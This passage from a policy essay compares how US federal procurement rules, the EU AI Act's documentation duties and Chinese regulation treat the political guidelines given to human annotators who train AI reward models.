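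In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Under the second principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

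A secret guideline telling annotators to reward one party's view of abortion would break the neutrality principle. A lean that annotators happen to share, or that a reward model inherits from its base model, would not obviously break it, because nobody intended the lean. The principle therefore covers the employer's influence much better than the annotators'. An employer can also keep a partisan guideline if it discloses the judgement the guideline contains. The order allows vendors to do this through a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or other documents, so they don't have to publish the guidelines.

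The two principles can also conflict. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements, and most of the models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. A vendor with such a model might have to either leave the lean in place or correct it with political labels, and the correction would itself be an intentional judgement.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, explained in December 2025 what they should ask for. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every vendor must supply four things:

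- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document, or "card", on the model, system or data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to mention annotators or their guidelines. Hickok quotes OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which mentions data that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Readers can learn from this that people contributed data, but not who they were or what OpenAI told them to prefer.

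An agency may ask for more if it needs to. OMB suggests asking for system prompts, bias test results, and anything the developer did in pre-training (on large amounts of text) or post-training (the later stages, such as RLHF) that affects the accuracy of answers. An agency could reasonably use the last item to ask about annotation. It could also ask what training or development took place abroad, and in which country. The answer might reveal where annotators work but not what they were rewarding. OMB also suggests asking about changes made to comply with foreign regulations, so a vendor that had followed China's annotation rules might have to say so. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practicable.

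### The case for the US order and its record so far

The US government argues that it should hesitate to regulate private AI products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the policy as protection from biased answers. A buyer can reasonably specify what it wants, and giving vendors several ways to comply avoids prescribing one training method.

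But the order's only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor that wants to keep its federal contracts can tell which bias the government is most likely to look for. It may correct a left-leaning bias and ignore a right-leaning one, even though the principle covers both.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the guidance a good starting point but criticizes how it is enforced. Vendors test their own models, and users' complaints go to the vendor, not the government. Agencies must put the terms into new contracts. They must also change existing contracts before extending them, but until then only "to the extent practicable". Several large AI companies already had contracts, including xAI, which had agreed in September 2025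 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency.

Hickok belongs to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of several groups that had told OMB that Grok violated the order. They cited its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. Hickok writes that by late March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. National security systems are exempt from OMB's requirements, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them to those systems. Hickok is a party to the dispute, and her examples concern Grok's answers, which may have had causes other than annotation. Still, the episode suggests that the order posed little risk to vendors at that time.

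The order can't have caused the best-known changes in political guidelines, which came before it. xAI's instructions leaked in February 2025, and Apple issued its revised guidelines that March. Companies may have anticipated the new administration's wishes, but it had not yet written any rule on the subject. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

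### Documentation in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Act does not prescribe which answer an annotator should prefer. The documentation requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

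Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". The last item seems to cover the reward signal. The annex does not mention labelling by name, but the Act's separate list for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, includes labelling procedures.

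The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act published in July 2025, is more specific. On its documentation form, developers describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data. A company could write that trained contractors compared answers under written guidelines, without attaching the guidelines. Regulators could ask further questions, but the Act requires them to protect trade secrets. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

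This approach lets a regulator examine annotation without giving the state a say in which political answer should be preferred, and it protects methods that companies consider valuable. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has not committed to the documentation form, although the Act's own duties still apply to it. People who want to know what annotators were told complain that they can't read what the regulators receive.

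Chalkidis last updated his survey a month after the EU duties began, when the latest reports from OpenAI and Anthropic still did not explain their use of human labels. A month is too short to judge the law, and a company could comply fully without publishing anything more about its annotators.

### One guideline under the three sets of rules

Suppose an employer tells annotators to rank an answer that blames the government for unemployment below one that doesn't. The annotators follow the guideline, and the labels are the same wherever the company sells its assistant.

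| | China | United States, federal purchases | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules require of the judgement | An answer with a listed risk may not win | Truthfulness and no hidden partisan judgement | Nothing, under the documentation duties |
| Whether the employer may use the guideline | Probably, and it may be the safer choice | Only if it discloses the judgement | Yes, but it must document its training |
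| Who may learn of it | Regulators during an inspection | Users, if the vendor discloses it, and agencies that ask | Regulators on request |

China prescribes part of how annotators judge answers, the United States requires neutrality but accepts disclosure as a way to comply, and the EU requires disclosure to officials. A Chinese employer could still be in breach if the favoured answer contained false information, which the rules also list as a risk. Only the US rule could entitle users to learn how answers were judged, but it applies only to models the government buys, so the same company's private customers would have no such right.
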